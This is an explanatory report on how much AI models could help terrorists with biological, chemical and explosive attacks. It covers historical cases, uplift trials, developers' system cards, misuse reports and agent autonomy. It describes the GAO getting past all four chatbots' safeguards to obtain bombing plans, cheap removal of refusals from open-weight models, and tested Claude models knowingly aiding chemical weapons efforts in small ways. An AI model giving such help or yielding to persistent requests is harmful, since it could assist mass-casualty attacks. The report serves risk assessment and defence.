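The harm from most weapons is roughly proportional to how much the attacker releases and how many people are nearby. A contagious pathogen is different because each victim can infect others. If every infected person infects two more, ten cases lead to about 10 million new cases in the 20th round of infection. An outbreak that began with one case instead of 1,000 would reach the same size only ten rounds later, because ten doublings multiply the number of new cases by 1,024. The amount an attacker can produce and deliver has limited the harm from chemical attacks, but it limits the harm from a contagious pathogen much less.

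No real epidemic keeps growing at that rate, because people become immune or stay at home, and governments restrict travel and distribute vaccines. But *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that a single attack could spread worldwide before anyone could mount an effective defence.

Natural pandemics give a sense of the scale. The Cipher Brief cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that COVID-19 killed 0.09% of the world's population, about seven million people, and says the Black Death killed 40% of Europe's. The COVID-19 figure is probably too low, since the WHO has also estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. On that estimate, COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard of 10 million deaths. The Cipher Brief expects faster vaccine development, aided by AI, to shorten another pandemic, but notes that attackers could also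 use AI to develop more virulent diseases.

Only nuclear weapons, among the other four types, could cause harm on this scale, and it would take many warheads. States already own those warheads and did not need a general-purpose AI model to build them. The Cipher Brief considers the use of nuclear weapons by irresponsible leaders a more likely source of the next global shock than terrorism or another pandemic. That may be right, but safeguards against misuse of a general-purpose model would do little to prevent such use.

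Grouping the weapons together can hide how unusual contagion is. Chin describes CBRN harm as linear, meaning it follows a simple chain of cause and effect, and as mostly confined to those directly involved. A nerve agent released in a train fits that description reasonably well, but an epidemic doesn't, because each infection leads to more, and people on other continents can die of it.

Attackers also can't aim a contagious pathogen. It would eventually reach their own families and supporters, which should deter groups that want territory or political concessions. The people most likely to want one are individuals bent on mass killing and cults that hope for the end of the world. Few such groups have had the means to try, but one attempted several kinds of weapon in the 1990s.

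### What past attacks show about the obstacles

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that had tens of thousands of followers and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists. It tried biological weapons first, releasing botulinum toxin and anthrax in the Tokyo area in the early 1990s, but these releases killed no one. The anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines and was harmless to the people who breathed it.

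The cult then turned to chemical weapons, and on March 20, 1995, members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the crowded Tokyo subway. Most accounts put the death toll at 13, although Breaking Defense gives 19. Thousands more sought treatment, and by common estimates about 50 people were severely injured. The attack would therefore only just meet the threshold in the American state laws of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, even though the group had far more money and expertise than almost any other terrorist organization.

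Aum made mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, including the choice of a harmless strain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports a similar concern from CNAS, a Washington think tank, which warned that AI could speed up non-state groups' acquisition of biological agents by troubleshooting failed experiments. Aum's record can also be read as evidence that a chatbot's advice would not help an amateur very much, since a rich organization with its own scientists could do no better. Which reading is right depends largely on whether a model can pass on skill as well as facts, which researchers have started to measure in uplift trials.

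In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on biological weapons defence at a government laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. He died in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender had the expertise, the laboratory and the dangerous strain that Aum lacked, and still killed fewer people than the cult did with sarin. The post is a poor way to expose large numbers of people to anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. The sender also may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible, since the first letters advised taking penicillin.

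On April 19, 1995, a month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb that killed 168 people. Terry Nichols had helped him prepare. According to Breaking Defense, the attackers had learned what they needed from military training, published manuals and a novel. Their conventional bomb killed about nine times as many people as the subway attack and the anthrax letters combined.

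These cases fit the stage-by-stage comparison fairly well. Aum failed at biology for lack of skill, and its sarin did limited damage because of problems with production and delivery. The anthrax sender got past production but chose a delivery method that kept the number of victims low, and no obstacle stopped the bombers. Still, a few attacks from before modern AI are weak evidence about the future. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. The old cases can show where attackers needed help, but not how many would have succeeded with it.

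### Whether explosives belong on the list

Explosives killed more people than any other weapon in these examples, yet most developers leave them out of their catastrophic-risk thresholds. The Forum's document sets out the biological thresholds of six companies as of May 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three companies' thresholds refer to CBRN weapons or threats as a group, and none mention explosives. Because the document covers biological thresholds, a company could have had a rule on explosives elsewhere.

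MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, grouped high-yield explosives with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sorts the hazards of chatbots into 13 categories, one of which, indiscriminate weapons, includes all five kinds. The benchmark tested seven of the 13 categories with 43,090 prompts. The researchers kept specialist terms out of the prompts to avoid spreading dangerous information, and they acknowledged that this made the tests less effective. They also warned against using this first version to judge whether a system was safe.

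MLCommons and the developers were doing different jobs, which probably explains much of the difference. This kind of benchmark tests whether a chatbot responds acceptably to a request, and a chatbot should refuse to help with a truck bomb just as it should with nerve gas. Adding explosives to the list has little downside. A capability threshold can delay or stop a model's release, so a developer has more reason to reserve it for the largest harms.

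Whether the Oklahoma City bombing counts as a catastrophe depends on the threshold. It killed 168 people, which is above the state laws' threshold of 50 and xAI's of 100, but well below the 1,000 in Britain's risk register and the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths, about 20,000 times as many or more. Even in California, the death toll alone would not be enough, because the weapons clause in SB 53 omits explosives.

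Breaking Defense makes a strong argument for including explosives. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and bombs, so making ordinary attacks slightly more effective could kill many more. The article compares the Oklahoma City bombing with the Boston Marathon bombing, for which it gives five deaths, and attributes much of the difference to better access to information. It makes the same comparison between the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, and the Islamic State's Paris attacks, which killed 130. Better planning and logistics made the Paris attacks deadlier, and AI can assist with both.

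There is also more evidence that people have actually misused AI for conventional weapons than for the other kinds. Police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group. They described using leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and operate captured weapons. According to the article, US government investigators also obtained plans for mass-casualty bombings from four well-known chatbots, but none of the real cases has yet been a mass-casualty catastrophe.

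Other specialists expect less dramatic effects. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. That preference makes an attack with an exotic weapon less likely, but not an attack with a bomb. Broekaret and Clarke, who have studied extremists' use of AI, are also sceptical of talk of pandemonium, but they think tools that make attacks easier to plan are especially useful to decentralised groups and the individuals they inspire.

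A better reason for leaving explosives out is that a model adds less to what attackers can already do, because bomb-making information is older and more widespread than information about weapons that only specialists understand. A single bomb also has a limited reach. And if developers included every common weapon that kills many people over a year, they would have trouble excluding guns and vehicles, yet they can't sensibly set a catastrophic-risk threshold for advice about driving a truck. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article about the CSIS study, reports that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of the attacks recorded in the past decade.

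The case for including explosives therefore depends on what inclusion requires of developers. They have good reason to make models refuse requests for help with bombs, to look for accounts that make such requests and to hire people who understand conventional terrorism, as Breaking Defense recommends. Halting a release is harder to justify when a model only repeats what an attacker could find in a manual. It would be easier to justify if tests showed that the model made novices much better at building large bombs. Developers can also track conventional weapons capabilities without classifying them as catastrophic. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models, has measured such capabilities. The team found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only scarce, highly trained experts could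 do.

### Which attackers developers prepare for

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article in Time, Hersman and Nelson (2026) say that the field is too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They want companies to pay more attention to states and organized groups, and to chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that aren't contagious.

A 2023 demonstration illustrates why pandemics attract so much attention. Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a meeting at the White House complex. He said that they held ingredients for a deadly pandemic and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Because he was an expert, the demonstration could not show whether someone without his training would have understood the chatbot's answers, let alone carried out the work.

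Hersman and Nelson's most useful point is that making a chemical weapon involves entirely different steps from making a virus, so testing a model on one reveals little about its ability to help with the other. A model could be poor at laboratory biology but quite good at chemistry, and a developer that tested only biology would not find out. They complain that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical attacks or improvised explosives. They add that AI could help people get around export controls and hide their tracks. That would make models relevant to acquiring materials, the stage where advice otherwise seems to matter least.

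Hersman and Nelson's description of the industry is too broad in places. In the Forum's comparison, the six companies fully agreed only on the need to measure help for low-skilled people, which supports the complaint. But Meta's thresholds referred to small cells, Microsoft's and OpenAI's included help for experts, and Anthropic's higher threshold concerned state programmes. Five of the six mentioned chemical weapons or CBRN weapons in general. In writing, the companies had therefore gone beyond a single attacker with a virus. Hersman and Nelson's points about published tests and explosives are better supported.

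They also suggest that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack may be practising for a later biological one. Aum Shinrikyo moved in the opposite order, from failed biological attacks to sarin. In either case, a company that notices a user's interest in one of these weapons has reason to watch for interest in the others. But companies can't judge such signs alone. Hersman and Nelson point out that developers lack classified intelligence about attackers, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Both authors call for partnerships in which staff with security clearances can see both kinds of information.

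### How the first large attack might happen

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center, examines how errors by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a large cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and look for its causes. The paper's authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who has interviewed former Boko Haram members about their use of AI. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

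In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper said the group defined a major terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold taken from existing AI laws. He thought the type of attack was fairly easy to predict, since companies and government institutes already worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risks. He also thought it fairly predictable that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards.

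Casper said that with a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, an attacker would have to trick the model into giving help that its safeguards normally prevent. With an open model, an attacker might use the original, alter it to remove its refusals, or download a version that someone else has already altered. He estimated that removing the refusals would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

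His second prediction is useful because evidence could count against it. He would be wrong if attackers used a closed model with strong, layered safeguards. But people would have to judge the safeguards by their quality before the attack. Otherwise they could treat any successful attack as proof that the safeguards had been poor, and nothing could disprove the prediction.

Casper was less sure when such an attack might come. He saw credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and considered the evidence on cyberattacks much stronger than that on biological and chemical terrorism, where there is less open research and no major AI-assisted incident so far. He mentioned a case in India in which people had consulted models about substances such as the poison ricin. But consulting a model is an early step, and would-be poisoners have repeatedly failed to turn ricin into a weapon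 that kills many people.

Judging by where attackers have got stuck, biological and chemical weapons are the two kinds for which better technical advice could remove a serious obstacle, so the pre-mortem's focus on them makes sense. Leaving out conventional explosives is harder to defend under its own definition of a major event. If someone used a model to plan another bombing like the one in Oklahoma City, the death toll would be more than three times the pre-mortem's threshold, but its predictions are about other kinds of attack.

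## How much AI models help someone trying to build a weapon

Splitting the expected harm from terrorism into attempts, success rate and severity, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* does, leads to a simple formula for the danger that a model adds:

*added deaths per year = attempts per year × added chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success*

As an invented example, suppose 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, and a model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the model adds 20 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths a year.

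"Expected" means an average over many possible years. In this example the model adds, on average, one successful attack every 25 years, and in most years nobody dies. The chance that a decade passes with no successful attack is about 82% without the model and 55% with it, even though the model triples the danger. A decade with no successful attack would therefore be weak evidence that models are harmless.

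The formula assumes the model changes only the chance of success. If it also led ten more groups to try, the expected toll would rise from 200 deaths a year to 900, an increase of 700 instead of 400.

Nobody can measure most of these inputs well. Plotters hide, many give up early, and the known cases are too few and too varied to give a yearly rate. Deaths per success are even harder to estimate for a contagious pathogen, because one rare pandemic can dominate the average. If one success in 100 killed 10 million people and the rest killed 10,000 each, the 400 expected deaths would become about 4,400. The number of added deaths also depends on the starting chance of success. Tripling a 0.1% chance adds 0.2 percentage points, but tripling a 1% chance adds two points and ten times as many expected deaths. Most of the evidence concerns how much a model improves people's performance, because researchers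 can test that in experiments, but this evidence covers only parts of an attack.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The least realistic evidence comes from knowledge tests, in which developers score a model's answers to expert-written questions. These tests are cheap and can be repeated with every new model, so developers can use them to track change over time. Models now do very well on them, and on the Virology Capabilities Test the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists. A low score is fairly reassuring, because a model can't teach material it gets wrong, but a high score is much harder to interpret. The tests involve no human learners, and novices may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

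Computer-based tasks can test how people perform when they use a model. Researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they answer questions, design experiments or write code. The difference between the groups directly measures uplift for planning and design, but it does not show whether anyone could carry out the plan.

Laboratory trials add the physical work, in which cells can die and samples can get contaminated. These trials are slow and expensive, and researchers use harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. They also usually leave out acquiring materials and delivering the weapon.

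Records of real misuse are the only evidence about the number of attempts, because only they involve people who may want to cause harm. But they have no comparison group, so an investigator who catches someone consulting a chatbot can't determine what would have happened without it. The investigator often can't tell what the person intended, either. The records also leave out everyone who escaped notice.

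### Novices working at a computer

Two research teams published uplift trials in February 2026, and their results appear to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means on a computer, and an LLM is a large language model.) Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding or design task, either with or without models.

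Everyone could search the internet. Those with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large improvement of about 3.4 times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one.

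Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, they scored 41%, against 10% for novices without models and 31% for experts. They beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models, so this does not show that a novice with a chatbot generally matches a trained virologist.

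The one exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the main relevant scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may have come from finding the right information. The evidence for this is thin, because the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

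On many tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In molecular biology, for instance, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use models better, even if the models stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models may be lowering one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, which they say includes both expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise but can't support the one about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study did any laboratory work, and the researchers call the effect on such work an open question. They also report that 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but the measure is indirect, and the participants were answering test questions rather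 than planning an attack.

### Novices working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory how much AI models help novices. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, so the groups should have differed little in other ways.

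Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the usual safety filters.

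The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, and the result does not show that models were useless. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

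After seeing how few people had finished, the team designed an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The estimated probability that they helped at all was about 86%.

The models showed signs of helping earlier in the process. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without models, and they finished about six days sooner. They had more trouble with molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA, because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.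 That makes sense for skills such as judging whether cells look healthy, which are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial settles little, as applying the 1.4 to the invented example shows. A 0.1% chance of success would become 0.14%, adding 80 expected deaths a year. At the top of the interval, the model would add 324 expected deaths a year, and at the bottom it would prevent 52 by misleading attackers. Even this range is too narrow, since success at one laboratory task is far from success in an attack. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

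The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, was one of the trial's two funders. The researchers say they consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main measure in advance, which would have made it hard to change the headline result afterwards.

### Why both results can be right

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
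|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Questions, coding and design on a computer | Hands-on tasks in a laboratory |
| Time available | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main result without models | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the central tasks |
| Main result with models | Just over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the central tasks |
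| Ratio of the two rates | About 3.4 | 0.79, or about 1.4 in the later pooled analysis |

The gap between the two studies is probably not just due to chance. An improvement of 3.4 times is above the top of the interval in the laboratory trial, but the comparison is rough because the two studies measured very different things.

A model can improve an answer by supplying a better one, but it can't do laboratory work itself. A person has to carry out its advice, and may misunderstand it, carry it out badly or fail to see that it is wrong. The laboratory trial tested for all of these problems, hardly any of which the computer-based tasks covered.

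Better information also matters less when people could have found enough of it anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after weeks of searching 80% of novices can work out a sound plan without a model, but only 10% of those can carry it out, so 8% succeed overall. A model that gives everyone a perfect plan raises that to only 10%, or 1.25 times as many. If only 5% could plan without a model, the same plan would multiply success by 20. The laboratory participants had about 156 hours, and they could learn from failed experiments as well as from websites. Extra time can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the computer-based study the scores of people without models barely improved with time.

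Policymakers should give more weight to the computer-based result when judging whether models spread expert knowledge, and to the laboratory result when judging how likely a novice is to produce a virus. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and today's are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because people will get better at using models and developers may connect models to equipment that automates laboratory work. Neither team studied experts, who can spot a model's mistakes and may gain more from its help.

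### What developers have found in their own models

Developers usually publish their judgements in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic separates the danger that a model helps someone produce known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from the danger that it helps someone develop new ones (CB-2).

Anthropic has treated CB-1 as a real possibility since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company's own trials with novices found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to a stricter safety designation for the model. Anthropic called the designation a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic's risk report from early 2026 still listed safeguards from that designation under CB-1.

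OpenAI's High rating covers much the same danger. The company first applied it in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, in July 2025, and gave GPT-5 the same rating in August. OpenAI also described the rating as precautionary, since it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies made their decisions when they could no longer show that the help was small, so neither decision is a measurement of uplift.

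CB-2 is a higher threshold, and Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached it. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

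No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but that it also cited research that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. An expert could save a lot of time with such a model and still end up with a plan that doesn't work.

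The estimates of time saved may be unreliable because they are people's opinions about what they could have done without the model. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models did help. Comparing the results with those of a second set of teams working without Mythos would give a more reliable estimate.

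Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complains that the company has not explained what result would have changed it. This is a serious weakness, because the lack of a stated stopping point makes the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that the company also revised the threshold for new weapons in August. Judgements from before and after that date may therefore not be directly comparable.

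The CB-2 judgement applies to the underlying model, but most customers can't use all of its abilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks, and that organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

Far less evidence is available on chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved when they operated a computer. In some tests, the models knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons, though only "in small ways". This showed that the models were sometimes willing to help, but not how much their help would have improved anyone's chances. A trial comparing how novices perform chemistry tasks with and without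 a model would be more informative. As Hersman and Nelson pointed out, results from biology can't substitute for such a trial.

### Misuse that Anthropic blocked

Trials recruit volunteers, so they don't show who seeks dangerous help in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the 154-page report includes five biological cases.

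In May, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), a scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. The virus causes fever and severe pain, and it normally spreads through mosquitoes rather than directly from person to person. Anthropic blocked the request. The company acknowledged that the work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but said it could also make the virus more dangerous.

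The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries partly because it was not sure what they wanted. The company found that they had got around controls meant to keep out users in certain regions and had tried to disguise the purpose of their work, and it banned their accounts. Hiding the purpose is suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked country might also do it to get ordinary research past a strict filter.

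These cases therefore can't provide the number of attempts for the formula. Some of the five may not have been attempts to build a weapon, and Anthropic can count only what it notices on its own service. The cases do suggest that developers should worry about trained people as well as novices. Someone who applies for funding to alter a virus probably already has a laboratory and training. A model might save such a person weeks of work, and neither of the February trials measured that kind of help.

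Almost all the misuse in the report involved older or less powerful models. Anthropic said that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, it said the evidence was "no longer certain", so it had restricted a wide range of biology questions. Its decision on CB-2 two months later is consistent with this, because a model can give a scientist meaningful help with dangerous research and still fall short of a threshold for developing new weapons.

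### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, released the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the investigation. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the investigators used two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic damage. They tried each scenario on only two of the chatbots, and both chatbots given the bombing scenario produced bombing plans.

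All four chatbots at first refused some requests or otherwise triggered safeguards, but the investigators overcame the safeguards every time. They obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours, including targets, locations and methods. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

The investigators judged the plans "largely viable", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The plans still contained mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* mentions misplaced roads on a map and high walls that would have blocked an attacker's view. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one chatbot proposed a date that matched no scheduled event. The investigators did not test every instruction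 and did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

Anthropic objected that the investigators could not measure uplift because the test had no baseline from people without a model, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. According to IBTimes UK, the agency replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

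Anthropic's objection is correct about uplift, and GAO's own summary strengthens it. In the summary, GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The investigation did not set out to measure that difference in speed. A second team with the same scenarios and only a search engine could have tested it.

OpenAI argued that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added. The investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, as MeriTalk notes, so someone without that experience might have produced a worse plan. The agency agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not be used to rank the chatbots.

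The finding about safeguards still holds, because the investigators got help with bombings from chatbots trained to refuse it. Counting refusals would have been misleading. FedScoop reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and found that about a third had led to refusals, a third to harmless answers and a third to safer suggestions. The investigators still got what they wanted, because someone who keeps asking needs only a few useful answers.

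The test took place in the spring of 2026, and all four companies say they have since improved their products. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. That check was not independent and included no new requests.

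## How acting without supervision changes the danger

The people in the uplift trials had to carry out a model's advice themselves, and many of them failed. An *agent* is an AI system that does the work itself by running commands on a computer, reading the results and choosing the next step, sometimes for hours. *Autonomy* is the ability to complete long tasks without a person directing each step.

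Developers are giving AI systems more autonomy because it is useful. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that autonomy could save time and possibly lives in driving, drug discovery and software development. He also named uses where it may need limits, including systems that help build more capable versions of themselves.

### What changes when a model acts

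A novice who tried to break into a company's network on a chatbot's advice would have to type the commands, understand the errors and notice when the advice was wrong. With an agent, the novice might only have to state a goal. An attack carried out by an agent therefore requires even fewer skilled people than one that relies on a chatbot's advice. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that tests of dangerous abilities measure how much human work a model replaces, as well as what it enables a particular person to do.

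Agents also make it easy to make many attempts. Training a human specialist takes years, but anyone with the model and enough computing power can start another copy immediately. If a plan works one time in 100, then 300 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Copies of one model aren't fully independent, because they share gaps in knowledge and may all fail at the same point. Running them also costs money, and hundreds of similar sessions may alert the company that hosts the model, unless the attacker uses an open-weight model.

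Finally, an agent can cause harm that no person intended. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to free up storage space and the agent deletes the only backup of the patient records. A filter for malicious requests would not flag the instruction. The formula for added deaths also leaves out this kind of harm, because it starts from the number of attempts by attackers.

CSIS distinguishes dangerous ability from *misalignment*, which is behavior that developers and users didn't intend. A model can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it ignores a request to keep its answers short. The risk is greatest when a highly capable agent pursues a goal its operators didn't intend.

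### The arithmetic of long tasks

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. An agent that is 95% reliable per step completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and one that is 99% reliable completes it about 82% of the time.

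| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length of task with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | About 693 steps |

Small gains in reliability therefore make much longer tasks possible. Raising an agent's success rate at each step from 99% to 99.9% cuts its error rate to a tenth, which lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success.

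The formula leaves out error correction. Agents can read an error message and try again, so a failed step often only slows them down. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right repairs four of every five mistakes, only 1% of its steps fail permanently, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic. An agent that misunderstands the goal at the start may get every later step wrong, and real tasks usually mix a few hard steps with many easy ones. Some errors can't be repaired, such as a clumsy move that alerts a company's security staff and may end an attack.

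The formula also describes only one run. If an agent has a 36% chance of completing a task, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. Misuse can become practical at lower reliability than ordinary use, because an attacker can often tolerate several failures, while a business could not use an agent that got the payroll wrong most months.

### How long a task models can finish

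METR measures autonomy with *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR estimated the horizons from more than a hundred software tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would, and it can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours.

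The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

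Time horizon estimates are less certain for recent models than for older ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that models were outgrowing the set of tasks then in use, which made the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. A test can't locate the point where a model starts to fail if too few of its tasks are hard enough. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but affected earlier models less. But when METR changed its tasks in January, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the earlier margins of error.

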